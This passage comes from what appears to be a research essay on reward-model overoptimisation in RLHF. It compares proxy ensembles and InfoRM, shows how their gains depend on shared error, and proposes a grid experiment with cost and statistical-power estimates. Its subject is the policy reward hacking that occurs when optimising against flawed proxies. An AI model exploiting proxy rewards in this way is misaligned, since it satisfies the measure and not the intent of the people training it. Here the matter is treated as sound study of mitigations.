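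Even if two experiments used proxies with exactly the same agreement, the same mitigation could succeed in one and fail in the other. Ensembles show this most simply. Suppose that five proxies each agree with the gold model on 70% of pairs, and that their errors follow the normal model from the earlier discussion of best-of-n. The benefit of averaging their scores depends on how much of their error is shared:

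| Share of error variance common to all five | Agreement of the ensemble | Gold gain, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1.51 |
| Half | 74% | 1.21 |
| All | 70% | 1.04 |

A single proxy also gains 1.04, so the ensemble gains between nothing and nearly 50% more than a single proxy, even though every member has the same agreement. Proxies trained on separate samples with too few pairs would probably belong near the top of the table, and proxies that had all learned the same human bias would belong near the bottom.

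The table also shows that an ensemble is partly just a better proxy. To find out whether it offers anything more, an experimenter would have to compare it with a single reward model that agrees with held-out human preferences as often as the whole ensemble does.

The same question applies to InfoRM because it also changes the reward model. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to compress each response into an internal summary that keeps what predicts the preference label and discards other information. The method also penalises the policy for responses whose summaries are unusually far from those of the starting policy's responses.

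Compression should help if the proxy has picked up an accidental pattern from limited data. It is less likely to help if labellers consistently favour long answers, because length then predicts the label and a compressed reward model would probably still use it. A proxy with 70% agreement could have either problem, so agreement alone doesn't show whether compression is likely to help.

A setting tuned for one proxy may work badly for another, as the SignCert-PO thresholds did. If an experimenter tunes each method on one proxy and reuses those settings for the others, a method's effectiveness can appear to depend on proxy quality when only its best setting does. Retuning for every proxy avoids this but requires many more gold verdicts.

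### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A grid experiment would vary the quality of the proxy, the source of its errors, the mitigation and the amount of optimisation independently, with the same starting policy and gold model throughout. The experimenter would first create proxies at five levels of held-out agreement, from about 55% to 90%, and reach each level in three ways:

- by training on too few pairs,
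- by reversing labels at random,
- by adding a bonus for length to the gold score before it decides the labels.

Results would be measured by the original gold score, without the bonus, so the third kind of proxy would have a bias that counts as an error. The most accurate proxies might have to be slightly altered copies of the gold model.

Six methods would be enough for a first test: a KL penalty alone, reference resets, gradient regularisation, SignCert-PO, an ensemble and InfoRM. Each method would be tried with four settings in every cell of the grid, and the setting that did best on validation prompts would then get three new runs for the test. Varying the amount of optimisation would need no extra runs, because saved checkpoints allow the methods to be compared at equal numbers of steps and at equal KL divergence.

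This comes to 360 tuning runs and 270 test runs. A run of 2,000 steps at the speed that Ono and colleagues report for Pythia 1B takes about 33 GPU-hours, so the grid would need about 21,000, plus the cost of training the reward models. The possible results would have different consequences for a developer:

| Result | What a developer could conclude |
|---|---|
| The same method wins everywhere | A test with one intermediate proxy is enough to choose a method |
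| The winner changes with agreement but not with the source of error | The developer should use results from proxies with similar agreement |
| The winner changes with the source of error at equal agreement | Agreement alone cannot show which results apply |
| The winner changes with the amount of optimisation | The test must also match the planned length of training |

Individual comparisons would still be noisy with three runs per cell. If runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the change in the gap between two methods between any two quality levels has a standard error of 5.8 points. Fitting a straight line to the results from all five levels and all three sources of error would reduce the standard error to about 3 points for the change from the lowest level to the highest, which is enough to detect a reversal of 10 points but not one of 3 or 4.

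A team with less computing power could drop the middle levels and test two proxies, one that clearly overoptimises under standard training and one as accurate as the reward model the team plans to use. With 12 runs of each method on each proxy, the standard error of the change in the gap would be about 2.9 points. For two methods and one source of error, this would take 48 test runs, or about 1,600 GPU-hours.
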